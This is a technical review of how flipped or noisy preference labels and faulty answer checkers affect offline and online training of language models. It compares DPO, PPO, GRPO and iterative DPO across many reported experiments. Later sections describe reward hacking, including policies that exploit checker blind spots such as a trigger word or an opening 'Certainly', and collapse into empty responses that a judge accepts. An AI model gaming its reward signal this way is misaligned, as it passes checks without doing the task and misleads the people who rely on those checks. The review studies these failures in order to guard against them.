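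Nishimori and colleagues prove that their method tolerates some one-sided errors, such as a higher error rate when the first response is better than when the second is. One of their examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. The proof doesn't cover this annotator, because it requires error rates below 50% and the annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better. They leave error rates that vary between pairs to future work.

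Methods that estimate which labels are wrong can help only if the model's own ranking is more reliable than the labels. If the policy has already learned to favour long answers, its ranking matches the biased labels and conflicts with the correct ones, so the method flips those instead. Cho and colleagues checked for this self-confirmation. With 20% of labels corrupted, a random corrupted pair had a higher flip weight than a random uncorrupted one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weights are therefore useful but far from reliable, and Cho and colleagues concede that the method may fail when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. FA-DPO can in principle learn that errors depend on length, but only if someone thinks to include length among its features.

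Genuine disagreement between annotators is also hard to detect. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO's average tie weight was 8.1% for pairs on which annotators agreed, 9.0% for pairs on which they disagreed and 10.0% for pairs that most of them called a tie. The weights rise in the right order, but the differences are too small to change training much. PLC-DPO did better with artificial ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

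### Reward models and online training

Most of these corrections also work for a reward model, with the difference between its two scores in place of $h$. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on the movie reviews by training reward models with 40% of labels flipped and then running PPO. Average sentiment was 0.78 with the usual loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing helped here, although it had lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.83 in the DPO runs, possibly because PPO optimizes for high-scoring responses, which makes an overconfident reward model more harmful.

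The strongest result for bounded losses comes from a toy reward model. Nishimori and colleagues trained a network to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits, making 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the usual loss, but only from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. That 10-point advantage is much larger than the one in their language-model tests, which trained on each pair only once. A hundred passes give a network enough time to memorize flipped labels, so bounded losses may matter most when training is long.

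Symmetric losses preserve only the ranking of responses, which is a drawback when training a reward model for PPO. PPO trades reward against the KL penalty, so the size of the reward gaps determines how far the policy moves. With a symmetric loss, that size depends on details such as when the reward model's training stopped. Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's guarantee requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't reduce that share.

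All of this corrects the original labels before PPO starts. Iterative DPO creates new labels in every round, and a developer could apply rDPO or PLC-DPO to those as well, but the assumption of random flips fits them poorly. A reward model repeats the same error each time it scores the same pair, and its error rate changes as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. An ε that was right in the first round may be wrong by the third. Fresh labels from many different people fit the assumption better, since their careless mistakes are at least independent.

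DPO-COV, which has offline and online versions, combines a correction for corrupted labels with restraints on over-optimization and length. When a judge favours long answers in every round, the length restraint may be more useful than the label correction, because it targets the bias directly and does not require the policy to identify wrong labels.

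## Experiments that train offline and online methods from the same flawed labels

With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO and reinforcement learning would learn the same policy from the same flipped labels. A few experiments measure how much they differ in practice by training both on the same corrupted labels.

### Fixed pairs against three rounds of new responses

Zhang, Zhou and Cai ran the closest comparison in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's HH dialogues, each with two responses. They sampled the labels from the preference probabilities of a gold reward model built on Mistral-7B, so the response with the lower gold reward was sometimes labeled as preferred. They then flipped 0%, 30% or 45% of the labels.

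Offline DPO made one pass over the labelled pairs. Iterative DPO used the same labels only to train a separate preference model, which started from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint. Each of its three rounds used a third of the prompts. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, the preference model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The gold reward model compared each finished policy's responses with the starting model's and with the dataset's preferred responses. Each win rate below is the mean of those two comparisons.

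| Added flips ε | Labels that contradict the gold ranking | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 30% | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | about 42% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | about 48% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

The second column matters because, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai report, about 30% of the original labels disagreed with the gold ranking before any flips were added. Some of the added flips correct labels that were already wrong, so total disagreement rises only to 42% at ε = 30% and 48% at ε = 45%. In the worst condition, right labels outnumber wrong ones by only about 190 out of 4,700, and that surplus typically varies by about 70 in either direction by chance.

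Iterative DPO led offline DPO by 9 points with no added flips and by 5 points at 30%, but trailed by 26 points at 45%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the offline methods as more robust, and those methods did lose less performance as flips increased, though offline DPO was still behind at 30%. Almost all of the gap at 30% came from the comparison with the dataset's preferred responses. Against the starting model, iterative DPO won 67.2% of the time and offline DPO 66.0%.

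Which method ranks higher also depends on when training stops. After two rounds, iterative DPO trailed offline DPO at every flip rate, but with 30% of labels flipped it gained another 10 points in the third round. A fourth round might have widened the lead or started to reverse it.

### How a slightly wrong preference model can ruin a policy

With 45% of labels flipped, offline DPO won 52.1% of comparisons with the starting model, so it had barely changed. Iterative DPO won 24.4% after one round and 16.8% after three. Random labels would have left the policy near its starting point, so the preference model must have given high scores fairly consistently to responses that the gold model scored low.

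Picking the best and worst of eight makes such an error worse. Suppose the preference model's scores and the gold scores for one prompt's responses both follow bell curves, with correlation $\rho$ between them. For two random responses, the two models agree on the winner with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The best and worst of eight lie about 2.5 times as far apart in the preference model's scores as two random responses do, which moves the agreement further from 50% in whichever direction it already leaned:

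| Correlation with the gold scores | Right labels on random pairs | Right labels on best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 66% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 47% | 42% |
| −0.2 | 44% | 34% |

A mediocre preference model therefore produces quite good labels, which probably helps explain why iterative DPO does so well on cleaner data. But if the preference model is slightly worse than chance, most of its labels are wrong. DPO treats each label as certain, and the same preference model labels all three rounds, so its errors push the policy in the same direction each time.

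A preference model can end up worse than chance even when 52% of its training labels are right. The surplus of 190 correct labels is spread over many features of the text, so the flips can easily reverse the apparent effect of a feature such as length. If the policy's own responses differ mainly in that feature, the preference model will rank them in the wrong order while still ranking the dataset's pairs slightly better than chance. This explanation is untested, because Zhang, Zhou and Cai don't report how well the preference model trained on flipped labels ranked the new responses. They also give a single result per condition, without error bars. Another random choice of which labels to flip might have produced a preference model slightly better than chance, and a policy slightly better than the starting model.

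### Keeping the preference model's uncertainty

DP3O, the method that Zhang, Zhou and Cai propose, uses an explicit preference model but doesn't generate new responses. The preference model estimates the probability $p$ that the response labelled as better really is better. The policy then trains on the dataset's own pairs with the loss

$$-\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p\big]\log\sigma(h) \;-\; (1-\alpha)(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

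where $h$ is the implicit reward gap and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha = 1$ this is plain DPO.

DP3O's win rate was 68.0% with no added flips, 59.6% at 30% flips and 39.9% at 45%. It beat offline DPO at every noise level, and at 30% it also beat iterative DPO by 5 points. A simple calculation suggests that soft labels are safer because they preserve the preference model's uncertainty. At 45% flips, a well-fitted preference model gives the better response a probability of at most 55%, even when it is obviously better, so with $\alpha = 0$ the policy stops at a gap of 0.2. Iterative DPO turns 55%, or even 51%, into a label that is treated as certain.

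With 30% of labels flipped, offline rDPO, which assumed a flip rate of 30% throughout, did about as well as iterative DPO without generating new responses. Their win rates were 55.0% for rDPO and 54.4% for iterative DPO.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also tried soft labels inside the iterative loop, but only without added flips. Soft labels raised the final win rate in that setting from 72.7% to 74.3%. The same run at 45% flips would have been much more informative. If soft labels had prevented the collapse, the likely cause would be hard labels; otherwise, it would more likely be the new responses themselves.

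### Does a reward model resist wrong labels better than a policy?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute much of the online advantage to the separate preference model, whereas earlier work mostly credited the fresh responses. To test this, they ran iterative DPO with the policy's implicit reward as the labeller. This version reached 66.8%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO and 72.7% for iterative DPO with the explicit preference model. On these figures, fresh responses account for about 3.5 points of the 9.4-point advantage and the better labeller for about 6. The experiment added no label flips.

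They also chose the winner of each HH training pair at random and trained two models on these labels from the same Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, one with DPO and one as a reward model. After three passes, DPO's training loss was close to zero, so it had memorized the random labels. Its loss on untouched validation pairs rose substantially. The reward model's loss stayed near ln 2 = 0.69, the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of winning, on both the training and validation pairs. The result held for every β they tried.

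Their explanation is that the DPO model can represent more preference functions. A reward model turns its final hidden state into a score with about 2,000 weights, while a language model turns it into word probabilities with about 103 million. This difference is weak evidence, because both models also share a body with over a billion parameters, which could memorize many labels. A more convincing part of the argument is that DPO's implicit reward adds up a log ratio for every token, so small changes in many token probabilities can produce a large reward gap, whereas the reward model outputs a single number.

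The test doesn't explain why offline DPO got worse in the main experiment. In that experiment, DPO made one pass over the labels at a tenth of the test's learning rate, so the policy had little chance to memorize them.

The test also doesn't show that a reward model is safe to use with bad labels. The loss depends on the size of the reward gaps, but iterative DPO uses only the order of the rewards. If a reward model's scores for eight responses differ by 0.01, its loss is still almost exactly 0.69, and it looks as if it has learned nothing. But it still ranks the responses, and DPO treats the top one as certainly better than the bottom one. Because the scores depend on features of the text and favour the same features each time, a policy trained on those rankings can move steadily in an arbitrary direction, and most arbitrary directions make responses worse. A reward model can therefore resist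 memorizing random labels and still cause the kind of collapse seen when 45% of labels were flipped.

Results on ranking accuracy also tentatively favour explicit reward models. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, trained Llama2-7B with DPO-type and PPO-type methods on dialogue data with 10 to 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy fell for both types as the flip rate rose. In their charts, the PPO-type accuracies start at roughly 86%, while the DPO-type accuracies go down to roughly 60%. For PPO, though, this accuracy presumably describes the reward model rather than the policy trained on its scores.

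A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the policy's performance. Ivison and colleagues added training data to a 13-billion-parameter reward model and raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. But PPO training with the improved model produced a policy that scored slightly lower on average across their evaluations, 61.6 against 62.2.

Reward models are not immune to flips in any case. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 68.1% to 60.0% for HH and from 72.6% to 62.6% for UltraFeedback. The model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, fell from 83.9% to 60.6% on RewardBench, losing more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. (The paper's other RewardBench figures need some caution, since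 the row for UltraFeedback with 40% flips repeats the row for HH with no flips digit for digit.)

### DPO, best-of-20 and GRPO on the same labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made another direct comparison in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels in HH and in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, and trained both a DPO policy and a reward model on each version. In most tests of the reward model, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of 20 responses from the starting model, without training a policy. For one language model on HH, they also used it to train a policy with GRPO. GPT-5 compared the resulting responses with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

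| Model and data | Method | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| | Best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| | Best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| | Best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
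| | Best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | GRPO | 55.0% | 54.0% | 48.5% |

Neither DPO nor the methods that use a reward model were consistently more robust. With Llama on summaries, flipping 40% of the labels removed about three quarters of DPO's lead over the starting model but only a third of the reward model's lead. With Qwen on HH, DPO kept about a third of its lead, while best-of-20 and GRPO both dropped below 50%.

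The 43.9% score for best-of-20 resembles the collapse in iterative DPO. If 20% of HH's original labels are wrong, 44% of the labels in this experiment are wrong, which falls between the two noisy conditions in the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai. The reward model may have picked worse than chance, since random picks would score about 50% against responses sampled the same way. But the opponent was the starting model's default output, and if that output tends to be better than a random sample, even random picks would score below 50%.

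GRPO's decline of 6.5 points is much smaller than DPO's 17.2, but GRPO had little gain to lose, since it was only 5 points above an even match without added flips. Using the same kind of reward model just to pick from 20 responses reached 63.4%, so the training set-up probably limited GRPO. Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt, and GRPO usually scales each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. With two responses, this scaling reinforces the higher-scoring one equally however small the difference in reward. This version of GRPO, like iterative DPO, therefore probably discarded the reward model's uncertainty.

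Label flips did about as much harm when they were more likely for pairs with similar rewards as when they were random. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested both kinds at an average flip rate of 40%. With Qwen on HH, DPO's win rate was 56.4% when flips were more likely for similar pairs and 58.2% when they were random. The win rates for best-of-20 were 46.0% and 43.9%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

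### Corrections that work on both routes

Because offline and online methods start from the same labels, a correction can often help both. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained both the DPO policy and the reward model with the exact likelihood of randomly flipped labels, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected. For Qwen on HH with 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised the win rate from 58.2% to 73.0% for DPO, from 43.9% to 58.2% for best-of-20 and from 48.5% to 56.5% for GRPO. Corrected GRPO with 40% of labels flipped also beat uncorrected GRPO with no labels flipped.

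The comparison somewhat favours the corrections, because the researchers chose the best of three assumed flip rates in each condition, while plain DPO had one fixed setting. They prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, but the proof holds only if everyone agreed on every pair before the flips. Where people disagree, the loss turns a modest majority into a certainty. At the highest rate they assumed, about 44%, any majority above 56% pushes the gap towards infinity.

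Kong and colleagues correct the labels before offline or online training. They first train a helper model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. For every other pair, they measure how much less probability the helper assigns to the labelled winner than to the labelled loser. They add the clearest cases to the helper's training data, flipping the labels that look wrong, and repeat. After a few rounds, the differences for right and wrong labels form two fairly separate groups, and the researchers flip every label whose difference is above a threshold. The method depends on the trusted pairs, because without them the two groups overlapped completely.

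Zhang, Jing and colleagues need no trusted labels for the filtering itself. They train two reward models, each on the pairs that have the lowest loss under the other. With 40% of HH labels flipped, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached only 67.6%, presumably because it kept the pairs that agreed with its existing mistakes. The method also helped with two DPO policies. On Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, the better of the two policies won 63% of comparisons with the reference responses, against 46.5% for plain DPO, counting ties as half a win.

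### How far the policy follows a damaged reward model

Best-of-20 limits the damage a bad reward model can do, because it can only choose among responses sampled from the starting model. Choosing the best of $n$ responses moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2 for $n = 20$. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It often leads to overoptimization, where true quality rises at first and then falls as training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

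Wrong labels make the problem worse. Zhang, Jing and colleagues ran PPO with two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained on clean labels and one with 30% of labels flipped, and used a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold standard. With clean labels, the gold score kept rising. With flipped labels, it fell later in training, even as the policy moved further from the reference model than in the clean run. The final win rate was 74.3% with clean labels and 48.7% with flipped labels.

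That loss of 26 points is far larger than DPO's loss on helpfulness prompts in the same paper. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate on those prompts, counting ties as half, fell from 86.0% to 78.5%. The PPO and DPO runs come from separate experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive. The contrast also depends on the task. At the same flip rate, DPO's win rate fell by 22 points on Reddit summaries and rose by 5 on harmlessness prompts.

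*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies the same effect with 25% label noise in the reward model's training data. With a single reward model, quality had clearly declined by a KL divergence of about 150, the highest value plotted. Combining several reward models prevented the decline even when PPO ran for 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, and the benefit persisted at 35% noise. This fits the idea that random flips leave each reward model with somewhat different errors, so a response that exploits one model's error is less likely to get a high score from the others. An ensemble would help much less against a bias in the labels, because every member would learn it. The experiments used reward models with only 44 million parameters and didn't include DPO.

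Repeated rounds of DPO fall between the offline and online methods. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends only a few rounds, usually fewer than ten, partly because continuous online training is more prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the response improving. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO on HH improved from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds without added label noise, but with added noise, later versions of the model got worse. Using a weighted merge of earlier policies as the reference model reduced the decline. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, by contrast, performance with 30% of labels flipped was still improving in the third round. The flip rate at which extra rounds become harmful probably depends on the preference model and on how far each round moves the policy.

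### PPO and DPO on ordinary datasets

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five datasets without adding artificial flips, so the only label errors were the datasets' own. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their tests. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

PPO's lead wasn't larger on the noisier datasets, though it should have been if it came from handling bad labels better. The lead was 1.2 points both on UltraFeedback, which has consistent GPT-4 labels, and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare models. It was only 0.1 points on HH, which has a reputation for noisy labels. The comparison is inconclusive because the five datasets differ in much more than label quality.

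The Chatbot Arena volunteers apparently tended to prefer more toxic responses, and both DPO and PPO learned this preference. The model's safety score was 91.8 before preference training, 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO, so it fell about half as far with PPO. PPO still achieved most of DPO's gain in following instructions, 5.5 points compared with 6.6, which suggests that it didn't simply learn less from the votes overall. It is unclear why PPO absorbed less of this bias, and because the result comes from a single dataset, it may not be a general advantage.

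### What else differed between the runs

Methods that start from the same labels rarely get the same resources. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, DP3O took 1.55 and offline DPO took 0.92. Offline DPO could have made more passes over the data in the time the other methods took. Those passes might have closed part of the gap at 30% flips, since a second pass over flipped labels recovered much of the lost performance in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. But they might instead have led DPO to memorize the wrong labels.

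Iterative DPO also generated about 37,600 new responses, while offline DPO had only the two per prompt in the dataset. Ivison and colleagues point out that PPO also uses additional generations. To separate the value of new responses from the value of their labels, an experimenter could have the gold reward model label the new responses in one run and the damaged preference model label them in another.

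The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Zhang, Zhou and Cai write that they used the same learning rate and batch size in all experiments, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the preference model than for DPO, and a batch twice as large. The explicit preference model may therefore rank responses better partly because it trained faster. It also had an advantage because the gold labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which it assumes. For GRPO, Wang, Liu and colleagues report one small configuration. A better one might have gained much more than 5 points on clean labels, and noisy labels might then have reduced the gain by more.

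The most serious gap is that none of the head-to-head results includes repeated runs with different random flips. Using many test prompts, even 1,000, reduces only the uncertainty about one trained model, not the uncertainty about how the outcome would change if other labels had flipped. That variation may be modest at 30% flips. At 45%, the preference model could end up slightly better or slightly worse than chance, which could determine whether iterative DPO improves the policy or ruins it.

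## Experiments in which the feedback on fresh responses is wrong

When a model trains on responses it has just produced, a wrong score changes what it produces next. If a bad response earns a high reward, the model produces more responses like it, and these can be wrongly rewarded too. Errors in a fixed dataset can't spread this way because its responses don't change during training.

### Artificial teachers for simulated robots

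The closest test of noisy comparisons between fresh outputs comes from robotics. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries out movements and a teacher compares pairs of short clips. A reward model learns from the comparisons while the robot trains on the model's scores. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, replaces the human teacher with a program that compares clips using the true reward and makes controlled errors. One artificial teacher makes mistakes mostly on close calls. Another flips 10% of its answers at random, which was enough to significantly lower the performance of leading algorithms.

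*RIME*, a 2024 method by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, keeps labels that roughly agree with the reward model, reverses those that contradict it very strongly and discards the rest. It outperformed earlier methods when up to 30% of labels were flipped. Like the DPO variants that reverse suspicious labels, it needs a model whose ranking is more reliable than the labels. Errors that depend on the robot's behaviour are harder to handle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of feedback errors in reinforcement learning, cites tests in which such errors significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method without explicit denoising often did better.

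### Right-or-wrong rewards are not preference pairs

For language models, most experiments with wrong feedback on fresh responses use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program checks each response against an answer key or runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 to that single response rather than comparing a pair. The checker can accept a wrong response with probability ρ⁺ (a false positive) or reject a correct one with probability ρ⁻ (a false negative).

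GRPO brings the two settings closer together. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation, so only differences within the group matter. On average a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, which leaves a gap of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

instead of 1. If both error rates equal ε, the gap is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink a difference in preference probabilities. Findings about random errors therefore carry over fairly well. Findings about differences in taste don't, because a correct answer is correct no matter who checks it.

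### The dispute over noisy rewards

In 2025, several experiments suggested that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In another run, the answer key contained only answers the researchers had classed as wrong, and the model still came within 5 points of the one trained on the correct key. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

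Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' answer key were correct. The key consisted of answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that failed to match the official ones, but some problems have several valid answers, and the matching software missed some answers written in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and refined the process by inspecting samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

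They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, so it learned nothing useful from the wrong answers beyond the format.

The cleaning may have missed some correct answers among those labeled wrong. Zhu and Kang first sampled 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time. A later check of 100 examples found no errors by the AI judge that filtered them, so the discrepancy may be due to chance. But if some correct answers did remain, a fully wrong key does even more damage than measured.

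Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. "Destructive" is a strong word for a 1.5-point drop. The evidence from real errors is more worrying. They corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 of the original queries were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones.

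Memorized test problems are one likely reason that purely random rewards helped. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares the gains on MATH-500 with results on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the model's training data. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on ten-step calculations. On this account, training taught the model the expected answer format, which let it reproduce answers it had already memorized.

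Shao and colleagues preferred a different explanation, based on GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the probability of each word. The limit allows larger absolute increases for words that are already likely, so even random rewards could strengthen the model's existing habits, such as solving problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges this account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it found that the limit's effect is too small to provide a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. The cause is still unresolved, but a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a training method tolerates wrong feedback.

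The result with 40% reversed rewards needs similar caution. A model that starts at 4.8% probably fails mostly because the checker can't read the format of its answers, and it can learn the right format from very noisy rewards. Not every model tolerated this much noise, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards.

### Fresh mistakes and fixed mistakes

The two sides also tested different errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and drew new random errors every time a problem came up. When they reversed the test results for a whole group of responses at once, the average reward on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run at error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. With three to six runs per setting,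 the uncertainty is larger than the differences measured at error rates up to 30%. At 20%, the interval for the change in reward runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing results for single responses did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group reversals and 0.884 for clean rewards. This may be because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. Reversing the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, and equal rewards leave the model unchanged. If each result flips separately with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one flips. If exactly one does, that program gets a normalized score of −2.65, and training strongly discourages a correct answer. Such updates tend to cancel out over time,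 but they make training noisier.

Errors in a wrong answer key can't cancel in this way. The database models were trained on their 600 examples ten times, with the same wrong queries on every pass. The two results are compatible because fresh random errors mostly slow learning, while fixed errors can teach the model something false.

### Wrong answers that the model can reach

Whether a fixed error in the answer key teaches the model something false depends on whether the model produces that wrong answer itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong answer "inactive" if it never appears among the model's own responses. Every response then gets a reward of 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and the only harm is wasted computation. An "active" wrong answer does appear, and training reinforces the responses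 that contain it.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with a growing share of wrong answers. The unreachable wrong answers were strings that the model was unlikely to produce. To create reachable ones, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

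| Share of wrong answers | Mathematics, unreachable | Mathematics, reachable | Other subjects, unreachable | Other subjects, reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

When 90% of the answers were unreachable errors, only 80 problems had a usable key, but the model still improved by 11 points in mathematics. When 90% were reachable errors, it ended below its starting point. The mathematics results are less clear at intermediate error rates, where scores for the two kinds of error differ by less than 2 points. The reachable errors were harsher than those in a real answer key, because they changed to match the model's latest mistakes instead of staying fixed.

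Wrong reference answers can do harm even when the model rarely produces them. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The model would almost never produce most of those numbers, but when only one of 16 responses matches, GRPO gives it a normalized score of 3.9 because every other response in the group failed. A few accidental matches can therefore move the model a long way in an arbitrary direction.

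Checkers can also have blind spots that a model can exploit on every problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests these with arithmetic tasks and deliberately faulty checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". When it accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it brought no more reward than solving the problem. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted these outcomes well. A blind spot may cause almost no errors at first, when few responses contain the trigger, and later account for nearly all the rewards.

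Training can also collapse when nobody has deliberately corrupted the feedback. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted.

### More sampling finds more wrong answers

Errors in the feedback affect training only if the model samples the responses they apply to, so the number of samples per prompt matters too. A wrong answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in 2% of pairs of samples and in 15% of groups of 16.

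Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in iterative DPO. Instead of a learned preference model, their version uses a checker that compares each response with an answer key and labels matching responses as winners and the others as losers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0". They found responses that matched the corrupted answers in 28.1% of samples when drawing 16 per problem, compared with 4.3% when drawing two.

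Rao and colleagues describe heavy sampling as an adversarial search for the checker's mistakes, but chance explains the numbers nearly as well, even if the model never learns to exploit the checker. If the rates refer to the corrupted problems and each response has a 2.2% chance of ending in "0", two samples include at least one match 4.3% of the time, and 16 samples do so 30% of the time.

The accuracy results complicate the case against heavy sampling:

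| Method | Matches with corrupted answers | Accuracy after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, 2 samples | 4.3% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Iterative DPO, 16 samples | 28.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| PACE, 2 or 3 samples | 4.9% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The run with 16 samples matched far more corrupted answers than the run with two, yet finished 6 points ahead. Rao and colleagues blame a shortage of training pairs in the two-sample run, which had 3,722 against 14,823. That can't be the whole explanation, because a two-sample run with a clean answer key reached 21.7% accuracy with only about 500 more pairs in the comparable snapshot. The share of wrong pairs also differed less than one would expect from the match rates. Each round processed 40,000 problems, 8,000 of them corrupted. If the match rates refer to those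 8,000, about 15% of the pairs were wrong with 16 samples and 9% with two.

Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, avoids searching for rare successes. If both responses fail, the model sees one of its failed attempts together with the answer from the key and writes a corrected solution. PACE keeps the correction only if the model can get the same answer again from the reasoning alone. This filter discards many corrupted problems because it is hard to write sound reasoning that leads to the false answer "0".

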